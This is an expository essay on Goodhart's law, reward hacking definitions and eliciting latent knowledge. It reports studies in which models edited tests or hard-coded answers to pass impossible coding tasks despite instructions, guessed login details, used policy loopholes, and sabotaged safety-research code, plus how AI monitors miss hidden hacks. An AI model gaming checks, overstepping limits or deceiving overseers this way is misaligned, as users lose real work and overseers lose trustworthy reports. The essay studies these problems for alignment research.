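Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the amount of comparison data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to pick from up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional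 to that, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. The fit was good (an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, where 1 is perfect), although the plain logarithm fit almost as well. The same pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

To explain this, Aouad and colleagues treat the quality of each answer as a separate draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so no method that uses them can do better than picking the best of 2M draws. The quality of the best of n draws grows only as fast as the square root of log n, which is also why a thousand times as many manuscripts raised the best quality available to the publisher only from 3.24 to 4.86. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

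### What if there is no true V?

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts, argues that people don't have a V, the true values that a proxy is supposed to track. To work out what a person wants, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things on different days. Other reasonable decisions would lead to different values. Steiner had set out to describe AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but came to think that framing the problem this way made no sense.

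If there is no V for U to match, Goodhart's law is a poor guide to design. A designer who reads it as a warning against any difference between U and V will conclude that every design fails. Steiner made a similar point in a comment on Demski's list of pointer problems. He found it odd that Demski warned about approximate value functions if they don't approximate anything in particular.

One reader of the series replied that Goodhart's law works better as an argument about the best case. Even if people do have true values, proxies for them fail under optimisation, and the situation can hardly be easier if there are no true values. That is a fair defence of the law as a warning, and Steiner agreed that the series was largely aimed at a naive picture in which people simply have a utility function. But Steiner asked in return how to say formally that an AI has gone wrong without a unique standard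 to judge it by, and the defence doesn't answer that question.

A better answer is to replace V with a set of acceptable value functions. Wentworth suggested something similar in the discussion of the pointers problem. If a person's preferences don't settle every comparison between outcomes, we can represent them with several utility functions, each of which does. An outcome is then bad if it is bad according to all of the functions, and we don't have to decide which function is right.

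Suppose there are two equally good ways to judge a manuscript, V₁ and V₂. Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8, so they usually agree. A reader's score is the average of the two plus a standard normal error. If a publisher picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 manuscripts, its expected score is about 4.47, and its expected quality is about 2.12 by either standard. The score is therefore too high by about 2.35 under both. If the errors were heavy-tailed, the chosen manuscript would be close to average by both standards.

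Steiner could accept most of this. The last post of the series, *Goodhart: Endgame*, argues that several accounts of what a person wants can all be acceptable. Steiner also says that in many supposed cases of Goodhart's law, people are simply wrong about what an AI will do when they switch it on. The officials in the cobra story wanted fewer cobras and got more, so they could see that the reward had failed without having a complete theory of their own values.

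Treating the target as a set of acceptable standards still leaves a problem. Suppose the publisher could see V₁ perfectly and chose by that alone. The best of 1,000 manuscripts would have a V₁ of 3.24 and an expected V₂ of 2.59. For the best of a million, the figures would be 4.86 and 3.89. The gap grows from 0.65 to 0.97, just as it would if V₁ were a noisy proxy for V₂. But V₁ is itself an acceptable standard and the publisher has made no error, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether this is a Goodhart effect.

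Applying Goodhart's law therefore requires some way to tell acceptable value functions from proxies, but not a single true V. For the believer in happy ghosts, it isn't clear that any function of real outcomes would be acceptable. Where several functions are acceptable, strong optimisation makes the choice between them matter more, because two standards can match on most manuscripts and still differ on which of a million is best.

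## Do AI systems hack rewards because the target is unclear?

In most of the cases researchers have measured, an unclear target was not the cause of reward hacking. The people who set the task knew what they wanted and wrote it down, and the AI system could often state what they wanted. But researchers tend to choose tasks with clear targets, because otherwise they couldn't count the hacks.

People may call a target unclear when a designer knows what they want but writes a reward that doesn't capture it, or when the system doesn't know what the designer wants. The pointers problem raises the further possibility that nothing definite corresponds to what the designer wants.

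### Defining a hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Each gives every policy (a rule for what the system does in each situation) an average total reward, J. The two functions are hackable if the system could follow some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other.

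In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no switch between fixed plans raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

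Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. It earns 0.5 on average under both functions. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so switching from that to the coin toss raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a system can follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Nearly every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, although a particular system may never find the hack.

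The condition also stays the same if R₁ and R₂ swap places, so it doesn't specify which of them is the true reward. The publisher's two equally good standards for manuscripts would count as hackable too, though neither is a proxy for the other.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this condition too demanding to be useful. They want a definition that covers only reasonable proxies, and that separates a hack from a result that is merely mediocre. To get both, they start from a base policy, which represents the kind of behaviour designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. The proxy must have a positive correlation with the true reward, R, in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

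J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, the two are correlated. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell from roughly −2,280 to −57,380.

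*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The definition may be too lenient in one respect. Suppose the clinic's system cures a third of the patients and edits the records of the rest. If the doctors' usual methods (the base policy) cured fewer, the patients are better off with the system, so this isn't reward hacking under the definition, although most people at the clinic would still call the edited records a hack.

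### Reward tampering

The edited records are also a case of reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a system observes from the reward its designers intended. A system can tamper with the reward function, which is usually a computer program, with the feedback that trains that program, or with the information the program receives. A system that edits patients' scores is tampering with the information. If it rewrote the program that turns scores into reward, it would be tampering with the reward function.

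Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from what they call gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward function without altering the process that produces the reward. The traffic example is gaming, because the simulator measured average speed correctly. Skalse and colleagues find this boundary somewhat imprecise, since designers could in principle write a reward function that penalises tampering, as long as its effects show up in the state the function evaluates.

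In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a system has to learn whether its user wants it to collect rocks or diamonds. It discovers that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. The target is unclear to the system at first, but the user knows which one they want.

### Where the true reward comes from

Each of these definitions compares what the system achieved with a true or intended reward that someone has to supply. Everitt and colleagues assume a single intended task for simplicity, and Laidlaw and colleagues write down a true reward for each of their simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues also use their definition to design a safeguard, a penalty for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. In the traffic simulator, the best version of this penalty raised the true reward to about −1,150, which is better than the base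 policy and close to the −930 they got by training on the true reward directly. They recommend a penalty strength proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so a higher correlation calls for a weaker penalty. But calculating r requires some way to measure the true reward.

In their chatbot experiment, they followed Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model as the true reward. In the other settings, they trained a system on the true reward to see how well it could do. They didn't do this for the chatbot because they had found that, with enough optimisation, the chatbot could hack the "true" reward as well. The large reward model was also a proxy, though a better one, which they had agreed to treat as the target.

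### What recent models do when the goal is plain

Researchers also test language models after training, when the models no longer receive rewards. A model hacks such a test if it gets a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. Some researchers call this specification gaming and use "reward hacking" only for similar behavior during training.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed a benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, that leaves little doubt about intent. They took two established sets of programming tasks, one of short problems and one of repairs to large existing programs. Each task has a written description and tests that check the finished program. They changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, a description may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. Any program that passes must therefore violate the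 description. Models were instructed not to change the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if the tests were wrong, so a model that followed the instructions would score 0%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks in which one test had a wrong answer. It passed 54% when the correct version of that test was also included, so that the two contradicted each other. It gamed the tests much less on short problems with one wrong answer, passing only 2.9%. Models gamed the tests in several ways. The Claude models usually edited the tests, while OpenAI's models more often wrote programs that returned whatever answer was needed to pass each test.

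If unclear instructions caused this behaviour, clearer instructions should end it. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest required models to follow the description and pass every test, which was impossible. A model that gamed the tests under those instructions was arguably doing half of what the user asked. The next version dropped the requirement to pass, but GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, still gamed more than 85% of the problems. Their rates fell sharply only under instructions to stop if the tests were wrong.

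Anthropic ran similar tests on its own models in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for impossible coding problems and impossible tasks that require operating a computer through its screen. The table compares how often models gamed each kind of task under looser or neutral instructions and under instructions meant to prevent gaming.

| Tasks | Model | Looser or neutral instructions | Instructions against gaming |
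|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Repairs (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Repairs (Zhong and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Coding (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
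| Computer use (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Clearer instructions usually reduced the gaming, so some of it may happen because it is unclear what the user wants when a task turns out to be impossible. But clearer instructions rarely eliminated the gaming, and Claude Opus 4.6 gamed the computer tasks more often after Anthropic told it not to. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test of five models in four scenarios, also found that o3 often gamed tasks even when told not to.

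When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate of gaming on repairs with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The description of the program was the same with or without the flag, so much of the OpenAI models' gaming seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up.

### What the models say about it

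The June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the AI testing nonprofit METR, covers tasks in software and AI research. The model o3 gamed about 0.7% of its attempts on one set of tasks and about 30% on another. METR suggested that the rate might be higher on the second set because o3 could see the whole scoring program. Seeing the program would make the tasks easier to game without making their goals any vaguer. When METR asked o3 after a hack whether its solution matched what the user had intended, it answered no ten times out of ten.

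Suppose a user asks for a faster program, and a model makes the timer show a lower number instead. If the model can also state that the user wanted a faster program, the pointers problem doesn't explain the failure, because the user's wish is definite and the model represents it well enough to put into words. The fault must lie in how the model uses that representation, and so in its motivation or in the training that shaped it. "Motivation" here only means whatever in the model determines which available action it takes.

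However, a model's later answer is weak evidence about what guided its actions. Asking whether a solution matched the user's intention may suggest that it didn't, and training may have taught the model to admit faults when asked. The ImpossibleBench results don't depend on what the models said about themselves. The written description settled what the program was supposed to do, regardless of what GPT-5 understood.

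### The effect of training

If training is at fault, different training should change how often models game the same task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, the model has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. It can report the problem or make up an answer that will pass a loose automatic check. In another, the model works in sales and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every frontier model tested gamed at least some attempts in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least.

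They then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training on reasoning, mainly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed the scoring more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the fact that much of this training uses code. Both models in a pair had the same instructions and scoring, so an unclear specification can't explain the difference between them. Some of the increase may come from skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to game it.

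More reasoning didn't reliably reduce gaming. All six models in that comparison gamed more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as often or more often with no reasoning. If models gamed tasks only because they hadn't thought about what the user meant, more reasoning should have reduced the rate.

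In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in coding environments that the company had used to train its real products. They gave a model documents describing possible hacks, then trained it in environments they knew it could hack. The model learned to hack them, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging code meant for safety research. In another version, the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The rewards were the same in both versions, but the model learned different things from them depending on whether hacking went against what people had said they wanted. That would be hard to explain if the model couldn't distinguish what was rewarded from what people had said they wanted.

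Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some training environments in which the model operated a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. The model then also guessed them in environments that hadn't rewarded it. Anthropic checked all the environments of this type and removed the faulty ones from later training. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in cheating during training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. Better training has probably reduced the problem without a new theory of what users want.

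### When informed people disagree about what counts

All of this evidence comes from tasks where researchers could say what counted as a hack, because they couldn't have measured hacking otherwise. The results therefore can't show how often the target is undefined in ordinary use, where some tasks are harder to judge.

*Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses a simulated customer-service test of Anthropic's model of that name. The policy in the test barred customers with the cheapest airline tickets from changing their flights. The model upgraded a customer to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flight, which counted as a failure under the test's scoring rules. Anthropic called it the kind of creative problem solving that its customers valued, but acknowledged that in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking.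 When testers rewrote the policy to say it was meant to prevent changes by any route, the model stopped using the loophole.

Here the instructions were unclear, but there may still have been a fact about what the airline wanted. A manager could have settled the matter in a sentence, and the rewritten policy more or less did. NIST, the US government's standards institute, takes a similar approach to cheating in AI evaluations. It asks whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator meant. For example, some models have found published answers to test questions by searching the internet. When the company Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosted many of these tests, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Users often want a model to look things up online, but an evaluator testing what a model can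 work out by itself does not, and can say so.

A hack that is hard to spot is also easy to mistake for a sign that the target is hard to define. Zhong and colleagues used AI monitors to look for gaming in records of their tests. The monitors caught 86–89% of it on short problems but only 42–65% on repairs, even though the same rule decided what counted as gaming in both cases. *EvilGenie* (2025), another set of coding tests, found an AI judge very effective at identifying reward hacking, but only "in unambiguous cases". A better judge would catch more hidden hacks, but it may not be able to resolve every ambiguous case.

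Suppose a newspaper trains an AI to write balanced summaries of political debates, using readers' ratings as the reward. The AI learns that readers give higher ratings when each side gets the same number of words, so it pads the weaker side's case. One editor thinks equal space is a large part of balance, and scores the new summaries 7 out of 10, up from 5 before training. Another thinks balance means giving arguments the weight they deserve, and scores the new summaries 4, down from 5. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the AI has hacked its reward if the second editor's standard is the true one, but not if the first editor's is.

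The editors may agree after some discussion, in which case their original instructions were only incomplete. But they may still disagree even if they both know everything about the summaries. Whether the AI hacked its reward then depends on what "balanced" refers to, and we can't determine that by learning more about the AI.

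## What does eliciting latent knowledge ask for, and which questions does it leave out?

In their report on ELK, Christiano and colleagues avoid disputes like the one between the newspaper's editors by asking whether a diamond is in its room, a question everyone understands. But an AI may have the answer when people don't, and nobody knows a reliable way to train it to tell them.

### The SmartVault

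The diamond is in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People rate these predicted videos by how good they look. The AI's planner searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video would get a high rating.

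Many of these sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake will get the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which the thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens. The AI may be able to stop the thief, but people reward it whenever they see a diamond, so it can learn to help the thief tape up the photo instead.

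So far this is ordinary reward hacking. More cameras would help, but a capable enough planner might fool them all, and the owner would have to keep finding new defenses against their own security system. Christiano and colleagues want to ask the AI instead. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has stolen it, the predictor must somehow take the photo on the lens into account. They would therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

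People can check the reporter's answers about simple plans, such as those of a much weaker AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious, but not its answers about plans they don't understand. The hope is that a reporter trained to answer the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

### Two reporters with the same marks

To see how this could fail, suppose that people and the predictor each use a Bayes net, a world model drawn as variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable affects the probabilities of another. People's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

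A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports the matching value from people's net. A human simulator instead uses the predicted video and the list of actions to work out where a person who saw both would think the diamond was. The table shows how each would answer if asked whether the diamond was in the room.

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
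|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a crude drawing | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters get full marks in training, so the marks can't be used to choose between them, and a million more examples like the first three wouldn't change that. Adding the fourth case could make things worse, because people who were fooled would mark the wrong answer as correct. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the planner can again get a high rating by fooling people. The human simulator can arise without any motive to deceive, because it is one of the rules that fit the training data.

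Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what makes a translation correct, or why a correct one should exist at all. For diamonds, the right translation is clear enough without a precise definition of correctness.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC studies the problem as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reporter. The breaker's world doesn't have to be likely, because ARC wants a method that works however AI systems turn out to think. But the breaker must show that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question when the AI knows the right one. The builder's method must also need little more computation than training the same AI without a reporter, because developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it.

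The builder starts by putting a skilled person in charge of the machinery. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and secretly uses one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows this is wrong and supplies the correct answer for training. Training then penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer, but not the direct translator.

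The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every example an operator can produce. It fails only when the planner uses a weakness that no person could think of, perhaps one that depends on an undiscovered fact about transistors.

If the problem is that people know too little, AI assistants could help them run experiments until they understand transistors as well as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are safe and honest. The breaker objects that this plan may take far more computation than training the predictor. Training adjusts the predictor's internal numbers to improve its predictions, whether or not anyone can understand the result, while science adds only ideas that people can follow. For example, an AI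 that explained why each protein folds into its shape might take much more computation to train than one that only predicted the shapes. If people can't catch up with the predictor using the computation available, some plans will still fool even the best-informed people, and a reporter that imitates those people will be wrong about those plans.

The builder next proposes that people adopt the best model that training can find, without waiting for science to discover it. A computer would search for the changes to people's own world model that most improve their predictions. People could then recognise the transistor attack themselves. The breaker answers that the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", which is an ontology mismatch. People who adopted such a model might predict the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

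Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the computer code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it. We could watch ourselves walking around in the simulation, and once someone found which parts of the code corresponded to people and tables, the match might "click into place". But ARC wants a procedure that recognises the right match for any model, and ARC doesn't have one. ELK and the pointers problem both involve finding this match, a task called ontology identification.

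### Preferring the simpler reporter

When two reporters get the same marks, the builder can still try to make training favour one of them, commonly by penalising complexity. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that loses marks for killing people. If nobody in the training data has purple hair, "don't kill people" and "don't kill people unless they have purple hair" fit the data equally well. The second rule is longer, so the penalty favours the first.

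The same penalty might favour the direct translator, because it needs only a dictionary that links human concepts to parts of the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people think about the world. The builder could train a reporter to answer only questions about where diamonds are, and its dictionary would then need only one entry.

The breaker points out that the human simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the dictionary can keep growing. Suppose the human simulator takes a million lines of code. If the predictor represents solid objects, the dictionary entry for "a person in the room" might take a hundred lines. If it represents molecules, the entry is longer because it must specify which arrangements of molecules count as a person. Atoms would make it even longer, and the fields of particle physics longer than that. If the dictionary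 ever passes a million lines, the penalty will favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't realistic, since physics doesn't have endless layers. But they note that the inner workings of existing AI systems already look complicated enough to make translation difficult. Their counterexample proves that a complexity penalty could fail, but it doesn't show how often one would.

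They also consider other penalties, including one for slow computation, and describe a counterexample to each, though they find some of these less convincing. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered.

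### Questions with a clear answer

Every counterexample in the game involves a question with a clear answer, because Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to narrow elicitation. The AI has to answer only questions that already mean something to people, and only when the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. It doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the original, the diamond has clearly been stolen. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, it is much less clear whether anyone has stolen it, so the breaker can't use that case as a counterexample.

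In the clinic, narrow elicitation covers whether the patients sleep better and whether they have gone back to work. If nothing definite corresponds to "depression", it doesn't cover whether they are less depressed. Christiano and colleagues explicitly set aside the complexity and possible incoherence of human values, as well as Goodhart effects.

ARC most wants a reporter to reveal whether things look fine for the usual reason. Suppose a camera shows someone having an ordinary day. The usual explanation is that the person really is having one, but somebody may have faked the footage, built a lifelike robot, hired an actor to look happy or put tiny computers in control of the person's neurons. If any of these happened, the reporter must not give the usual explanation. It doesn't have to give the true one, which might involve technology nobody has heard of, and ARC would accept "it just happened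 by chance" instead.

This allows the reporter to leave a lot out. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice. "It was random" is an acceptable report, since people didn't expect further explanation. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris because someone has hollowed out part of his brain and installed a machine that supplies the answer. The reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he learned it at school.

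Asking for reasons also avoids some old puzzles. One is whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, one at a time. In ARC's version, someone secretly replaces your chair at 7:05 with one that looks identical. At 7:06, a reporter would be wrong to tell you that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would be just as wrong if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, because something has certainly happened to the chair, even if people disagree about whether it is still the same one.

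Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate, and it builds one from scratch. ARC doesn't expect the reporter to say whether this is a strawberry, because it isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as one. But people can ask where it came from. If they want a strawberry that grew on a plant, they can ask where the plant came from too, and keep going until they reach a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual, which nobody doubts was a strawberry plant.

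The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up, proposes a method based on these questions about reasons. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and find out what inside the predictor made it predict a picture of a diamond. They would then check whether the same explanation held in each new case. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief leaves an atom-for-atom replica, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the original. Researchers wouldn't have to define "diamond" or "steal", because the method could treat the diamond as safe whenever the normal explanation held.

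However, someone still has to decide which explanations count as the same. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the original cases, a new defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to be there, and the method might flag it along with the fakes. One proposed remedy is to use both a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both give normal readings because the diamond is there, but if a thief tampers with them, their readings no longer share that cause. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says this work is mostly on hold and doubts that anyone there can yet explain how the method would work.

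### When the concept is wrong

The chair and the strawberry are borderline cases of sound concepts, whereas miasma is a mistaken concept. For centuries many people believed that miasma, or bad air, caused disease. Suppose people still believe this about flu, but their AI's world model contains viruses rather than miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma in the room.

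Christiano and colleagues lean towards yes, because something real caused the pattern that people explain by miasma. They would lean towards no if a poisoner had worked through the guest list. But they don't require either answer, and they write that they would never accept a case about miasma as a counterexample, because people's model of miasma isn't rich enough to support clear statements. They see deciding what the reporter should say as a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

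It is also a case of the pointers problem, which here is the question of what "miasma" corresponds to, if anything, in a model that contains viruses. ARC's tentative answer is roughly that miasma is whatever usually causes outbreaks. This would be good enough for people who only want to know whether to expect more illness, but it would mislead people who respond to miasma by perfuming the air, which does nothing to a virus. Even if an AI were willing to tell them everything it believes, someone would still have to decide whether it should answer "yes", answer "no" or explain viruses to them, though narrow elicitation doesn't require that explanation.

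### Leaving the hard questions for later

A reporter limited to clear questions can't be used to find out whether an AI's plan is good. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit and place the question far outside narrow elicitation, but they think people may not need to ask it yet. Just as the SmartVault only has to keep a diamond safe, an AI could keep people safe while they grow wiser and let their future selves decide what they ultimately want.

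They sketch how this might work. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock Ana's front door tonight. Ana uses the reporter to compare two versions of herself tomorrow, one if the AI locks the door and one if it doesn't, and chooses the one whose decisions she would rather rely on. If one of them has missed a meal, she will probably choose the other. She doesn't try to judge how locking the door would affect the distant future. The Ana she chooses then picks among possible versions of herself the day after, and so on. Because the AI must act tonight, it has to predict these later choices. Versions of Ana far along the chain will have learned enough to have views about the distant future, and the AI chooses the action it expects the last of them to like best.

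No AI could predict those views in any detail, but Christiano and colleagues don't think it would need to. Whatever Ana comes to want, she will probably be glad to be alive and to have resources, so the AI can protect her and keep her options open without knowing which ones she will choose.

The plan assumes that AI systems can keep people safe fairly easily while doing complicated things on their behalf. It also assumes that people are content for AI to cover the basics and leave other decisions to them, and that people reason sensibly when they make those decisions. Small mistakes could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

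### Do "safe" and "alive" stay clear?

The reporter is useful in this plan only if words like "safe" and "alive" stay clear all along the chain. Christiano and colleagues argue that they will in any future worth having, because if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. The AI can therefore avoid unclear cases without having to classify them correctly.

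This argument works well for "alive", at least for now. Nearly everyone is clearly alive or clearly dead, so an AI that avoids the cases in between gives up very little. It works less well for "happy", a latent variable much like "depressed". The clinic's patients sleep better but see fewer friends, so it may be unclear whether they are happier even if nothing has gone wrong. An AI that avoided every future of this kind would have few left to choose from. ARC could take happiness off the list and protect only plainer things, such as food and physical health, but the AI would then have no reason to prefer a future in which well-fed people were happy to one in which they were miserable.

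Even whether someone is alive could become unclear for a good reason. Suppose Ana has a disease that is destroying her brain cells, and her doctors offer to replace them a few at a time with tiny computers. ARC wants a reporter to catch cases where computers control someone's neurons, but Ana has asked for these computers. If the AI treats unclear cases as failures, it will block her treatment. If it doesn't, someone must decide whether the person who leaves the hospital will still be Ana, which is the ship of Theseus problem again. Asking where the parts came from doesn't help here, because everyone already knows. Ana can't leave the question to her future self either, because she may not have one without the treatment.

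The future self must also be someone Ana would want to rely on, and narrow elicitation can't ensure this. In one of ARC's examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips. Five years later, the person decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any point. The person doesn't understand how advertisements affect their values, so they see the effect as chance, and the reporter is allowed to describe it that way too.

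Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at all the futures that would have seemed equally good to the person beforehand. In nearly all of them the person saw a different advertisement and doesn't care much about paperclips, so the AI can disregard the exception. But they also describe a case in which this goes wrong. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, a future with ordinary air would be the exception, and the AI might conclude that careful thought leads to madness. They would prevent this by having the AI favour conditions similar to those in which people evolved.

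That seems sensible, but it depends on a view about which influences on a person are good, and an honest reporter can't supply that view. Demski met the same difficulty with the believer in ghosts, who might not endorse their own first reaction to the truth. ARC's plan gives people more time to deal with this difficulty, as long as nobody manipulates them in the meantime.

The later Alignment Research Center (ARC) post still supports a version of this plan, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world and defers to their future self on hard questions. The post treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. It also says that ARC has recently spent very little time on the question of what to align an AI to, and calls that question the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

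## Is honest reporting still hard when people and AI share the same concepts?

Honest reporting is still hard because an AI can share all its trainers' concepts and still learn to give the answers they will accept instead of the ones it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this difficulty. The paper assumes there is no ontology mismatch, so the difficulty would remain even if someone solved the pointers problem.

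### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which circles represent facts about the world, squares represent decisions and diamonds represent rewards. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first fact affects the second. An arrow from a circle to a square means that the decision-maker can see that fact before choosing.

The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Each measurement is a circle with an arrow to the square for the AI's answer. Another circle stands for whether the sun was shining, which the report doesn't mention. This circle has arrows to the measurements because sunshine affects them. It has no arrow to the square because the AI can't see whether the sun was shining. It also has no arrow to the diamond for the reward, because the developers can't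 see this either and so can't make the reward depend on it directly.

The AI may still be much better than the developers at working out whether the sun was shining, even when both have the same data. For example, a drone's operator may receive the same laser readings as the drone and find them meaningless, while the drone uses them to work out the shapes of the objects around it.

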